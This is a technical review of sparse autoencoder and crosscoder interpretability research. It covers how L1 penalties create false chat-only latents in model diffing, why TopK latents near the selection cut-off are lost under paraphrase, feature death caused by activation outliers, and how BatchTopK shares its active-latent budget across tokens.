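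Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those shared by both models, those specific to Claude 3 Sonnet, and those specific to the base model. Each model-specific group had between four and five thousand latents. The team called the work preliminary and reported that most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable.

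### How an L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

Anthropic's loss adds a penalty of λz(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for each latent on each token. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this penalty can make a feature shared by both models look exclusive to the chat model.

**Complete Shrinkage.** Suppose that a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and that λ = 1. Let c_chat and c_base be the latent's contributions to the two reconstructions, each equal to z times the length of the decoder vector. The loss is

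(c_chat − 1)² + (c_base − 0.4)² + c_chat + c_base.

As in the single-model case, the penalty reduces each contribution by λ/2, but not below zero. The chat contribution falls to 0.5 and the base contribution to 0. The latent's relative norm is then 1, although the feature has 40 per cent of its chat strength in the base model. Over many tokens, the base vector is zero whenever the feature's average strength in the base model, weighted by the latent's magnitude, is at most λ/2.

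Complete Shrinkage depends on the penalty adding the lengths of the two vectors. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined end to end, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), its pull on a short base vector would fade as that vector approached zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this version produces no model-specific latents, so Anthropic's three clear groups also depend on adding the lengths.

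**Latent Decoupling.** A feature may have the same unit-length direction and the same strength α in both models. One shared latent can represent it at a penalty of λα(1 + 1) = 2λα. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent can together represent it at the same penalty, λα(1 + 0) + λα(0 + 1) = 2λα. Both options give the same reconstruction, so the training loss does not favor the shared latent.

The split can also reduce the number of latents needed. If each model also uses the feature in some contexts where the other does not, an accurate description needs three latents: one shared, one base-only and one chat-only. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with just the base-only and chat-only latents, by activating both whenever the models share the feature.

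BatchTopK removes the penalty on decoder lengths that causes Complete Shrinkage. It also discourages Latent Decoupling, because a split pair of latents uses two places in the budget on a token instead of the one that a shared latent uses.

### Latent scaling

To find out how often these errors occur, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only latent and measured how much of it was present in the base model. They call the method latent scaling. It finds the single factor β that best fits the latent's chat contribution to a set of target vectors y_i, one per token:

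β = argmin Σ ‖β z_i d_chat − y_i‖² = Σ z_i (d_chat · y_i) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ z_i²)

They calculate β once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model, and divide the first by the second. When the targets are the activations themselves, a ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally. Two other choices of target separate the two causes:

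- The **error ratio** uses each model's activation minus the reconstruction from all the other latents. It is high when the base model contains the feature but no base decoder vector accounts for it, as in Complete Shrinkage.
- The **reconstruction ratio** uses each model's reconstruction. It is high when other latents already supply the feature to the base model, as in Latent Decoupling.

The table applies both ratios to simple cases with λ = 1 and no overlap between different features.

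| Case | Strength in chat, base | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the chat model | 5, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage | 1, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling | 5, 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Correctly shared latent | 5, 5 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.1 in the third row comes from ordinary shrinkage, which makes the base-only latent contribute 4.5 instead of 5 and leaves 0.5 in the error. Real features also overlap, so even a truly chat-specific latent can have ratios above zero. Minder and colleagues classed a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

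### From 3,176 chat-only latents to 134

The main experiment used Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The team trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of 26, each with 73,728 latents, using 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat data. They aimed for about 100 active latents per token in both.

Under L1, 3,176 latents appeared chat-only because their relative norm was at least 0.9. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, so both problems were common. The team also found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9. These pairs are candidates for Latent Decoupling, but about 60 per cent were active mainly in different contexts, so some may reflect a real difference in how the models use a feature.

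Under BatchTopK, only 134 latents appeared to be chat-only. Their error ratios were close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. BatchTopK had 301 latents with scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 under L1, so its smaller number of apparently chat-only latents did not come from missing genuine cases that L1 had found.

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more model pairs. Here a false latent is one that appears specific to the fine-tuned model but has a scaling ratio above 0.6.

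| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparent | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparent | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The first three rows are good evidence that BatchTopK labels latents more accurately. The last two are weaker evidence, because a method that labels no latents as specific makes no false attributions. An L1 crosscoder that another group trained on the Gemma pair showed the same signs of shrinkage and decoupling.

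BatchTopK reconstructed held-out Gemma activations modestly better than L1, explaining 87.6 per cent of the variance compared with about 84 per cent. The choice of method had a much larger effect on the scientific conclusion, since a researcher counting chat-only latents would have reported thousands of new features with L1 and about a hundred with BatchTopK. The two crosscoders also started training with decoder vectors of different lengths (0.05 for L1 and 1.0 for BatchTopK), which the team found necessary for convergence. The experiment therefore did not perfectly isolate the effect of the penalty, but the errors are the ones expected from the L1 loss.

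### Testing the latents on the chat model's output

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions z_j d_j,chat of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. If the selected latents affect the model's predictions, adding them should reduce the divergence.

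They did this on 512 conversations, using the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder. Under BatchTopK, the half with the higher norms reduced the divergence near the start of the response (tokens two to ten) by 50 per cent, and the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. Under L1, the half with the higher norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by scaling ratio instead, the top-ranked half nearly matched BatchTopK.

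The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful latents, but its decoder norms did not identify them. With all latents included, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by about 78 per cent near the start of responses and 59 per cent over whole responses. For both crosscoders, the part of the chat activation that they failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence over whole responses slightly more than the part they reconstructed.

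Many of the BatchTopK latents had a clear meaning. One had a magnitude of 48 when a user said the Eiffel Tower was in Texas and 0 when the user said it was in Paris. Another reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but 16 on "When are people scared?". Adding a latent for harmful requests made the model begin its answer to a question about making cheese with a refusal.

### One magnitude for two models

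These examples suggest that the magnitudes carry graded information, but the study did not test whether they are correct on each token. Latent scaling cannot test this because it fits one factor to all tokens. Suppose a feature has strength 4 on two tokens in both models, but the encoder gives magnitudes of 6 and 2. With a decoder vector of length one, β is (6 × 4 + 2 × 4) / (36 + 4) = 0.8 for each model. The ratio between the models is therefore 1, as it would be if both magnitudes were correct.

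The crosscoder's design is another source of error. The two models share each latent's magnitude, so a latent's contribution to one model is always the same multiple of its contribution to the other. If a feature has strengths 4 and 4 on two inputs in the chat model but 4 and 2 on the same inputs in the base model, a single latent cannot match all four values. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that the chat model uses in different contexts.

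Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a partial solution in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. They studied a small reasoning model, the student, before and after training in which a teacher model scores each token the student writes. Their BatchTopK crosscoder covered the teacher and both versions of the student. To read one version separately, they put its activation into both student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged. They also rescaled the activation to a standard average length, because the threshold that replaces the budget at inference makes a latent's activity sensitive to scale.

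The decoder norms barely differed between the two versions of the student, but about one in ten of the latents active on a typical token changed. In the setting with the largest changes, a latent for the word "Wait" was active 35 per cent less often after training. Across all three settings, more than 98 per cent of frequently used latents changed in overall frequency by less than 20 per cent. The method detects changes in use that decoder norms do not show, although Yu and colleagues did not compare the magnitudes with known feature strengths.

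Decoder norms can also mislead within one model. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK crosscoders across eight layers and found that a typical latent's decoder norms were spread almost evenly over them. But when they blanked out the input from one layer at a time, they found that the latent's magnitude depended on only about two layers. Decoder norms describe where a latent contributes to the reconstruction, which may not be the layers whose activations determine its magnitude.

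### Why a shared budget favours shared latents

BatchTopK crosscoders are also biased. They favor latents that contribute to both models because they rank latents by z(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over a chat-specific latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. Giving each model its own budget produced more latents that appeared to be chat-only, but it also increased Latent Decoupling and did not produce more genuinely chat-specific latents.

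Because of this study, later teams adopted BatchTopK without repeating the comparison with L1, and focused on the remaining bias. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested crosscoders on artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive to one model. The crosscoders learned exclusive features later than shared ones. Reserving some latents for each model helped recover more of the exclusive features but usually produced more false positives.

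The bias matters most when fine-tuning changes little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) examines ten models fine-tuned to have a specific false belief, preference or harmful tendency. A standard BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 200 found a latent responsible for the change in four or five of them (the paper gives both counts), and doubling the budget to 400 did not help. Kassem and colleagues argue that common shared latents take up the budget because rare changes contribute little to the reconstruction error. Their version, which reserves latents for the differences and adds a loss term for them, succeeded on all ten. When they compared a model with an identical copy, it found no latents for differences, and the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506.

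Another solution is to remove the shared part before training. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the chat activation minus the base activation. On the KL test, its reconstruction recovered 88 per cent of the gap between the models, compared with 60 per cent for the crosscoder. A much smaller version, with 2,304 latents and the same budget of 100, recovered 82 per cent.

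## GPT-2 under paraphrase: latents close to the per-token cut-off

A latent that represents harmful requests should be active on a harmful request however the user words it. This is harder to achieve with TopK than with a plain ReLU, because a rewording that leaves the latent's pre-activation unchanged can still push it out of the top k by raising the pre-activations of a few other latents.

### Measuring feature sensitivity

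Feature sensitivity is the chance that a latent active on one text is also active on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a way to measure it for thousands of latents. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent was active, asked for ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the latent. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79 per cent of the generated passages that did not activate their latent indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real ones, so poor imitations do not explain the failures.

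In September 2026, Huang and colleagues narrowed the test to paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK autoencoders on 768-dimensional activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 10 million tokens. GPT-4o reworded each source text and changed its sentence structure while keeping its meaning, and the team checked the paraphrases by hand. The main comparisons use 148 pairs of source and paraphrase. A final check uses 1,712 pairs from texts that were not used to choose the method.

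For each text, they averaged its token activations and ran the encoder once on the average, although the autoencoders were trained on the activations of single tokens. That mismatch affects several of the results below.

They also grouped latents by how often they are active. Rare latents are active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of tokens, medium latents on 5 to 50 per cent, and common latents on at least 50 per cent. The largest autoencoder, with 12,288 latents, had 2,599 rare, 511 medium and 24 common ones. Almost three quarters of the latents that were ever active fell below 0.5 per cent, and the team left these out of even the rare group because there were too few cases to measure.

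### Width or budget

Researchers who scale up an autoencoder often increase its width and its budget together. When Huang and colleagues went from 3,072 latents with k = 32 to 12,288 with k = 128, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common latents fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. To separate the effects of width and budget, they trained every combination of three widths and three budgets, with three random seeds each. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents for each width across all budgets, and for each budget across all widths.

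| Factor | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget: k = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising the budget from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while varying the width changed it by less than 2 points. But the larger budget improved reconstruction, and at the largest width the squared error fell from 1.35 to 0.89. A researcher who chose the budget by reconstruction error alone would therefore pick the least sensitive autoencoder.

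Tian and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. In Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, which use JumpReLU, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. At a given width, average sensitivity rose with the number of active latents.

The likely reason is that the two tests start from different texts. Most of Tian and colleagues' examples are texts on which the latent has its highest magnitudes. Huang and colleagues count every text on which the latent is active, so a larger budget adds texts on which it is only weakly active. Suppose a latent has pre-activations of 9, 5, 3, 1.5 and 1.2 on five texts, and paraphrasing lowers each by 0.5. With a cut-off of 2, the latent is active on three of the texts and on all three of their paraphrases, so its sensitivity is 1. If a larger budget lowers the cut-off to 1.1, the latent is active on all five texts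 but still on only three paraphrases. Its sensitivity falls to 0.6, even though it is still active on every text and paraphrase where it was active before.

The factorial experiment is therefore good evidence that a larger budget admits activity that a rewording can easily remove, but much weaker evidence that strong activity becomes less stable. "Rare" latents are also a different part of the dictionary in each combination of settings, because a latent is active on average on at most k/M of the tokens, where M is the number of latents. This limit is 0.26 per cent for k = 32 with 12,288 latents and 4.2 per cent for k = 128 with 3,072.

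Longer training reduced sensitivity more than a larger budget did. With 12,288 latents and k = 128, rare latents had a sensitivity of 0.793 after 200,000 training tokens, 0.748 after a million and 0.585 after 10 million.

### The top-k gap and the active margin

Huang and colleagues explain the losses by how close latents are to the cut-off, which they measure in two ways. The top-k gap for a whole input is the kth largest pre-activation minus the next largest. The active margin for each selected latent is its pre-activation minus the highest rejected one. With k = 3 and pre-activations of 6, 5, 4, 3.99 and 2, the gap is 0.01 and the three active margins are 2.01, 1.01 and 0.01.

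Gaps tend to be smaller lower in the ranking because more latents have moderate pre-activations than high ones. The share of texts with a gap below 0.01 was 10 per cent at k = 32, 27 per cent at k = 64 and 54 per cent at k = 128, and it barely changed with width.

The next table sorts the latents selected on the source texts into eight equal groups by active margin, for 12,288 latents and k = 128.

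| Active margin | Inactive on the paraphrase | Mean rank on source | Mean rank on paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | 94.1% | 120.0 | 156.3 |
| 0.16–0.34 | 89.6% | 104.0 | 133.4 |
| 0.34–0.56 | 83.0% | 87.9 | 119.5 |
| 0.56–0.88 | 67.7% | 71.9 | 99.2 |
| 0.88–1.31 | 44.7% | 56.0 | 79.7 |
| 1.31–2.10 | 20.3% | 40.6 | 57.3 |
| 2.10–4.47 | 8.0% | 25.6 | 37.7 |
| Above 4.47 | 0.6% | 10.0 | 13.0 |

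The trend is clear, but the highest rates are probably inflated. The groups together contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs in the full collection, so they seem to include every latent selected on the source, even those with negative pre-activations. The ReLU had already set those latents to zero, so a paraphrase could not deactivate them.

A second statistic, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen lost latent had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen retained one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. AUROC was 0.728 at layer 8, based on one autoencoder. At six other layers, with two autoencoders each, it declined from 0.850 at layer 4 to 0.747 at layer 11. The eight groups in the table would give about 0.90 for layer 8, so the 0.728 probably comes from a different set of cases, perhaps only latents that were really active. If so, the margin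 helps predict which latents are lost but leaves much unexplained.

Huang and colleagues also tested a Gemma Scope autoencoder, where this ambiguity does not arise because a latent above its JumpReLU threshold is active by definition. The margin is the distance from that threshold. Paraphrasing deactivated the latent in 61.8 per cent of the cases closest to the threshold and 1.5 per cent of those farthest from it. Weakly active latents are therefore easily lost under paraphrase even when latents do not compete for a fixed number of places.

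Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found similar losses with a smaller change to the text. They compared the latents active on a noun, such as "shovel", before and after adding adjectives such as "yellow". Typically 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's latents became inactive, even though the noun still referred to the same kind of object. Among the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80 per cent had pre-activations near zero on the noun, and only a few were strongly negative. Their main results come from an autoencoder without a fixed budget. They note that a fixed budget makes some losses unavoidable, because once k latents are active, each new one has to replace an old one.

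### Losing a place by rank or by sign

A paraphrase can deactivate a latent by pushing it out of the top k (a loss by rank) or by lowering its pre-activation to zero or less while it stays in the top k (a loss by sign). A loss by sign happens only on inputs where fewer than k latents are active.

The paper illustrates loss by rank with a sentence about the pop group BIGBANG. One latent ranked 128th on the source, the last place within the budget, with an active margin of 0.022. It ranked 155th on the paraphrase. But the example comes from a sample in which many latents had non-positive pre-activations on the source, so this latent may never have been active.

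Loss by sign seems to be common. In the third row of the table, 83 per cent of the latents were inactive on the paraphrase, although their mean rank there was 119.5, inside the top 128. Rank alone could explain this only if nearly all the lost latents ranked just past 128th.

These negative scores can be consistent with the remark by Gao and colleagues in 2024 that the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive at reasonable budgets, because that remark is about single tokens and the paraphrase test uses averages over tokens. Both teams studied layer 8 of GPT-2 small with 64-token contexts. Before selection, the encoder only multiplies by weights and adds an offset, so the pre-activation of an average is the average of the pre-activations. A latent that scores 10 on one token and −1 on the other 19 averages −0.45, so it is inactive in the test even though it is strongly active in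 the text. This affects the most specific latents most, and they are a large part of the reason for training wide dictionaries.

Results on single tokens support OpenAI's remark, at least for small budgets. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied public TopK autoencoders for the small Pythia models, with k = 16 or 32. The cut-off was typically above zero, at 6 to 15 per cent of the token's highest pre-activation.

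Li also defines the margin so that it covers both kinds of loss. For a selected latent with a positive pre-activation p, it is

p − max(highest rejected pre-activation, 0).

If p is 0.02 and the highest rejected pre-activation is −0.30, the margin by rank is 0.32, but a fall of just 0.02 takes the latent to zero and deactivates it. Li's formula gives this smaller margin. For the same reason, a narrow top-k gap below zero does not put any active latent at risk of deactivation, so the share of texts with narrow gaps at k = 128, 54 per cent, may overstate how crowded the cut-off is.

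Another way to avoid the mismatch is to train on averages as well. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does this by encoding the mean activation of a chunk of text and training the autoencoder to reconstruct that mean.

### Pairwise rank stabilisation

Huang and colleagues tried to make rare latents more stable by adding a term to the training loss. Pairwise rank stabilisation takes each latent i that is active on a source text and compares its pre-activation on the paraphrase, p_i, with those of the eight latents just below the cut-off there. It summarises the eight as

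B = log[(exp(p₁) + … + exp(p₈)) / 8],

a smooth average that gives more weight to the higher values. The penalty is

max(0, 0.01 − (p_i − B)),

averaged over the active latents and multiplied by 0.004. If B is 1.00 and the latent's pre-activation is 0.90, the penalty before weighting is 0.11, and training raises the latent or lowers its rivals. At 1.02 there is no penalty. The term does little against loss by sign. If B is −0.05, a latent at −0.04 satisfies it and remains inactive.

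The table compares this method with three alternatives, for 12,288 latents and k = 128. Without any added term, rare latents had a sensitivity of 0.585.

| Added training term | Change in rare sensitivity (points) | Texts with gap below 0.01 | Squared error | Latents ever active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.0% | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Pairwise rank stabilisation | +12.3 | 54.4% | 0.888 | 96.7% |
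| Agreement between active sets | +7.1 | 53.7% | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Contrastive alignment of pairs | −8.0 | 54.0% | 0.881 | 96.8% |
| Wider top-k gap on all inputs | −15.6 | 26.8% | 3.584 | 73.2% |

Widening the gap everywhere halved the share of narrow gaps, but it quadrupled the squared error and about a quarter of the dictionary's latents died. The term that widens the gap does not specify which latents should be above it. A source and its paraphrase can both have wide gaps and still activate different latents, so a wider gap does not by itself produce the intended stability. The drop in sensitivity is less certain than the damage to reconstruction, because another table in the paper gives a baseline of 0.454 for the same configuration, which would reduce the drop from 15.6 points to 3.0.

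On the held-out texts, rank stabilisation raised the sensitivity of GPT-2's rare latents by 8.8 points, from 0.467 to 0.555. It also helped at all 16 combinations of penalty weight and number of rivals tested on the original pairs. The gain was only 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and sensitivity fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

Huang and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to fewer latents lying close to the cut-off, since only 18.6 per cent of texts there had a gap below 0.01. But this share is a poor guide to sensitivity. In Qwen it was 74.4 per cent, higher than in GPT-2, yet rare latents already had a sensitivity of 0.929. This is partly because the models have different scales, so a gap of 0.01 is not comparable between them. Within GPT-2, the share fell from 66.5 to 54.0 per cent as training increased from 200,000 to 10 million tokens, but sensitivity also fell.

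A more serious problem is that most of the gain may not be specific to paraphrases. In a separate check, the team measured how often rare latents active on a source were also active on its paraphrase and on a paraphrase of some other text. Rank stabilisation raised the rate from 69.0 to 75.5 per cent on the source's own paraphrase and from 45.2 to 50.7 per cent on the unrelated one, so the difference grew by only one point. The added term rewards a higher pre-activation on the paraphrase but does not penalise a higher one on unrelated text, so making a latent active more often is an easy way to satisfy it.

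Some of the losses are also correct. In one pair, GPT-4o changed "Former secretary of state" to "ex-secretary of state". A latent that responds to the word "former" should become inactive, and training it to stay active would make it less accurate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some latents encode wording that a paraphrase removes, and that their work has not established whether the lost latents represented concepts people would recognise.

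### Small changes to a single token

Li tested the cut-off without paraphrases or averaging. In each case, Li set one active latent's magnitude to zero in one layer of a Pythia model and checked which latents the autoencoder selected at the next layer. Across five pairs of TopK autoencoders, the selection changed in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. The closest rejected latent was typically only 0.008 to 0.018 below the cut-off.

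When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in magnitudes. In a comparable ReLU autoencoder, latents that crossed zero accounted for 5 per cent. A ReLU latent passes through small magnitudes on its way to zero, whereas a TopK latent at a cut-off of 1 drops straight from 1 to 0 when another latent overtakes it. The jump is as large as the cut-off, so it should be larger with a small budget. With a budget so large that the cut-off is close to zero, more latents may enter or leave, but the magnitude of each changes little.

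These jumps exaggerate the change in the language model's activation. Decoding only the latents that entered or left gave a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the activation, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. In a test of subject–verb agreement, the entering latents accounted for only 8 per cent of the intervention's effect on the model's preference for the correct verb. A latent that appears or disappears near the cut-off is therefore weak evidence that the model represents something different.

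Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, disturbed the selection more severely by adding random noise to every pre-activation before TopK, hoping to encourage more general latents. Their autoencoders had 2,048 latents and k = 256, and took the activations of a one-layer language model as input. In an ordinary TopK autoencoder of this size, the median top-k gap was 0.0001. The smallest noise their design allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05, about 500 times the median gap.

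When the added noise had a standard deviation of about 0.22, two passes over the same token shared roughly 50 of their 256 selected latents, compared with 32 expected by chance. At the smallest noise level they shared only about 116, and explained variance fell to 74.9 per cent, from 90.0 per cent without noise. JumpReLU kept most of its selection at that level, while BatchTopK, which shares its budget across a batch, did no better than TopK. This is an extreme setting, with one latent in eight active on every token. Independent noise is also harsher than a paraphrase, which changes the activation itself and so tends to move latents with similar directions together.

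### A constant component can fix the ranking

The opposite failure is a selection that hardly changes at all. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced it to activations with a large constant component. If m is the mean activation and w is a latent's encoder weights, then before training, when the offsets are zero, the pre-activation is

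w·x = w·m + w·(x − m).

The first term is the same on every token, and only the second depends on the input. Suppose one entry of the activation is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. That entry adds about 10 to the pre-activation of a latent with a weight of 0.01 on it, and subtracts about 10 if the weight is −0.01. The same k latents then fill the budget on every token, and the rest are dead.

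To measure the problem, Simon and colleagues divide the length of the mean activation by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If this ratio is r, the share of latents that never enter the top k at the start of training is roughly

Φ(t − 4.26/r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, t depends on the share of latents the budget allows, and 4.26 corresponds to a sample of 100,000 inputs. For k = 64 and 8,192 latents, t is 2.42. The formula gives about 84 per cent at r = 3 and 98 per cent at r = 15. AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure with a ratio of about 15, did start with 98 per cent of its latents dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ratio predicted the ranking of initial death rates well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for latents excluded by TopK.

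Training can revive dead latents, but slowly. In artificial data with a ratio of 20, latents that had positive pre-activations but never reached the top k recovered within about 200,000 steps. Those with permanently negative pre-activations could recover only after training had moved the offset b to the mean. At ratios of 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead after two million steps. Setting b to the centre of the activations before training removes the constant term and cut AlphaFold3's initial death rate to below 5 per cent.

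GPT-2 has a ratio below 1 and almost no dead latents from this cause, so large constant entries are unlikely to explain its paraphrase results. But averaging over tokens could produce a milder version of the same effect. Each latent has an average pre-activation across all text, and averaging over a passage preserves it while shrinking the variation around it. Averaging 49 independent tokens would shrink that variation by a factor of seven. Tokens in the same passage are related, so the real reduction is smaller, but the ranking would still depend more on the latent and less on the text. That may be why rare latents, active on at most 5 per cent of tokens, were active on 45 per cent of the unrelated paraphrases.

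## BatchTopK on GPT-2 and Gemma: sharing the budget across tokens

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues listed the equal budget for every token as the first limitation of their TopK autoencoders, but they did not try fixing only the average across tokens. At the end of that year, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda published BatchTopK, which does this, and Kola Ayonrinde independently published almost the same rule under another name.

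### Reconstruction and prediction loss

Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with budgets of 16, 32 and 64. They used a billion tokens of web text, cut into sequences of at most 128 tokens. The GPT-2 dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 or 24,576 latents, and the Gemma dictionaries had 16,384.

"BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" compares BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU by normalised squared error and by how much the language model's next-token loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

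| Model | Compared with | Squared error | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | TopK | BatchTopK better in most settings | BatchTopK better in most settings |
| GPT-2 small | JumpReLU | BatchTopK better at every k | BatchTopK better at every k |
| Gemma 2 2B | TopK | BatchTopK better | BatchTopK better |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | BatchTopK better at every k | BatchTopK better only at k = 16 |

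The comparison with TopK is well controlled, because the two methods differ only in the selection step and use the same loss term for reviving dead latents. The comparison with JumpReLU is less controlled, because the team trained JumpReLU without a term for dead latents and matched its L0 only approximately. JumpReLU has no budget to set, so they adjusted its sparsity penalty until L0 was close to the target.

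On Gemma at k = 32 and 64, BatchTopK had lower squared error, but JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions. The two measures can rank the methods differently because squared error gives every direction in the activation the same weight, while the later layers depend on some directions more than others. Bussmann and colleagues do not explain the result. JumpReLU may preserve predictions better because it learns a separate threshold for each latent, so a latent with small but important values can have a low threshold, while BatchTopK applies one cut-off to all latents.

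*SynthSAEBench* (2026) later trained both methods on 200 million artificial activations and found roughly similar reconstruction and latent quality. BatchTopK still has a practical advantage, since a researcher can set the average L0 directly instead of searching for the penalty that produces it.

### From one active latent to more than 80

Bussmann and colleagues also counted how many latents a BatchTopK autoencoder activated on each token. Some tokens had only one, and others had more than 80. The marker that begins each text produces a separate peak at the low end of the counts. Nothing precedes this marker, so its activation is always the same. One latent pointing in the right direction could reproduce it, but TopK would still activate k latents.

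The peak is a clear case of a simple token needing fewer than k latents, but it can explain very little of BatchTopK's advantage. With sequences of 128 tokens and k = 32, cutting the marker to one latent frees 31 for the other 127 tokens, or about a quarter of a latent each, which makes their budget 0.8 per cent larger. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for squared error to their GPT-4 autoencoders. If it holds roughly for GPT-2, this increase would lower the error by about 0.1 per cent. Most of the gain over TopK presumably comes from differences between ordinary tokens.

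Researchers now often remove the marker before training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* drops it, along with any activation more than ten times the reference length. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards tokens whose activations are more than 20 times the average length, almost all of which are the first token of a sequence. In such training runs, sharing the budget can help only if ordinary tokens differ enough from one another.

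Bussmann and colleagues took the wide spread of counts as support for their view that tokens contain different numbers of features. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical, and in *SoftSAE* they call the variation under BatchTopK "largely incidental". A token with many high pre-activations may contain many features, but the high values may also be redundant. In the earlier example of overlapping directions, a latent had a pre-activation of 3 although its feature was absent. With a cut-off of 2, three such latents would be active alongside the one whose feature is present, so the token would take up four places in the budget when one would be enough.

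The example exaggerates the problem, because adding all three values spoils the reconstruction and training would therefore lower them. But the evidence does not rule out the objection, since Bussmann and colleagues did not compare their counts with any independent measure of how much a token's activation contains. *SoftSAE* and *AdaptiveK* (2025) respond to the objection by predicting a budget from each input, instead of letting a shared cut-off determine the count.

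### What fills the spare places

To test directly whether the extra latents TopK activates are meaningful, one could select tokens that need few latents and check whether the lowest-ranked latents TopK activates on them correspond to anything in the text. The closest existing measurements sort latents by magnitude but don't account for how many the token needed.

In the paraphrase experiments in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, latents just above the cut-off were most often inactive after a rewording. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used an intruder test, in which a judge picks out the example that does not belong and would be right 20 per cent of the time by guessing. Accuracy was lowest when the examples came from the weakest part of a latent's range. For the most interpretable latents, though, it stayed above 75 per cent even there, so weak activity is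 not all noise.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* gives figures for TopK itself, in models of images. For each latent, it finds the class of image that activates the latent most often and calculates what share of all the activating images belong to that class. It does this once with every image counted equally and once with images weighted by magnitude. These are the averages for one of its three models, a vision transformer:

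| Budget | Counted equally | Weighted by magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 24.4% | 41.7% |
| k = 64 | 12.7% | 31.2% |
| k = 128 | 6.5% | 22.4% |

The weighted share is higher at every budget, and for the other two models too, so a latent's strong activations are more likely to come from its main class than its weak ones are. Simple counting, rather than added noise, explains most of the fall from 24.4 to 6.5 per cent as the budget grows. The test set has 50,000 images, 50 in each class. With 8,192 latents and k = 128, the average latent is active on 781 images, and at most 50 of those, or 6.4 per cent, can come from one class.

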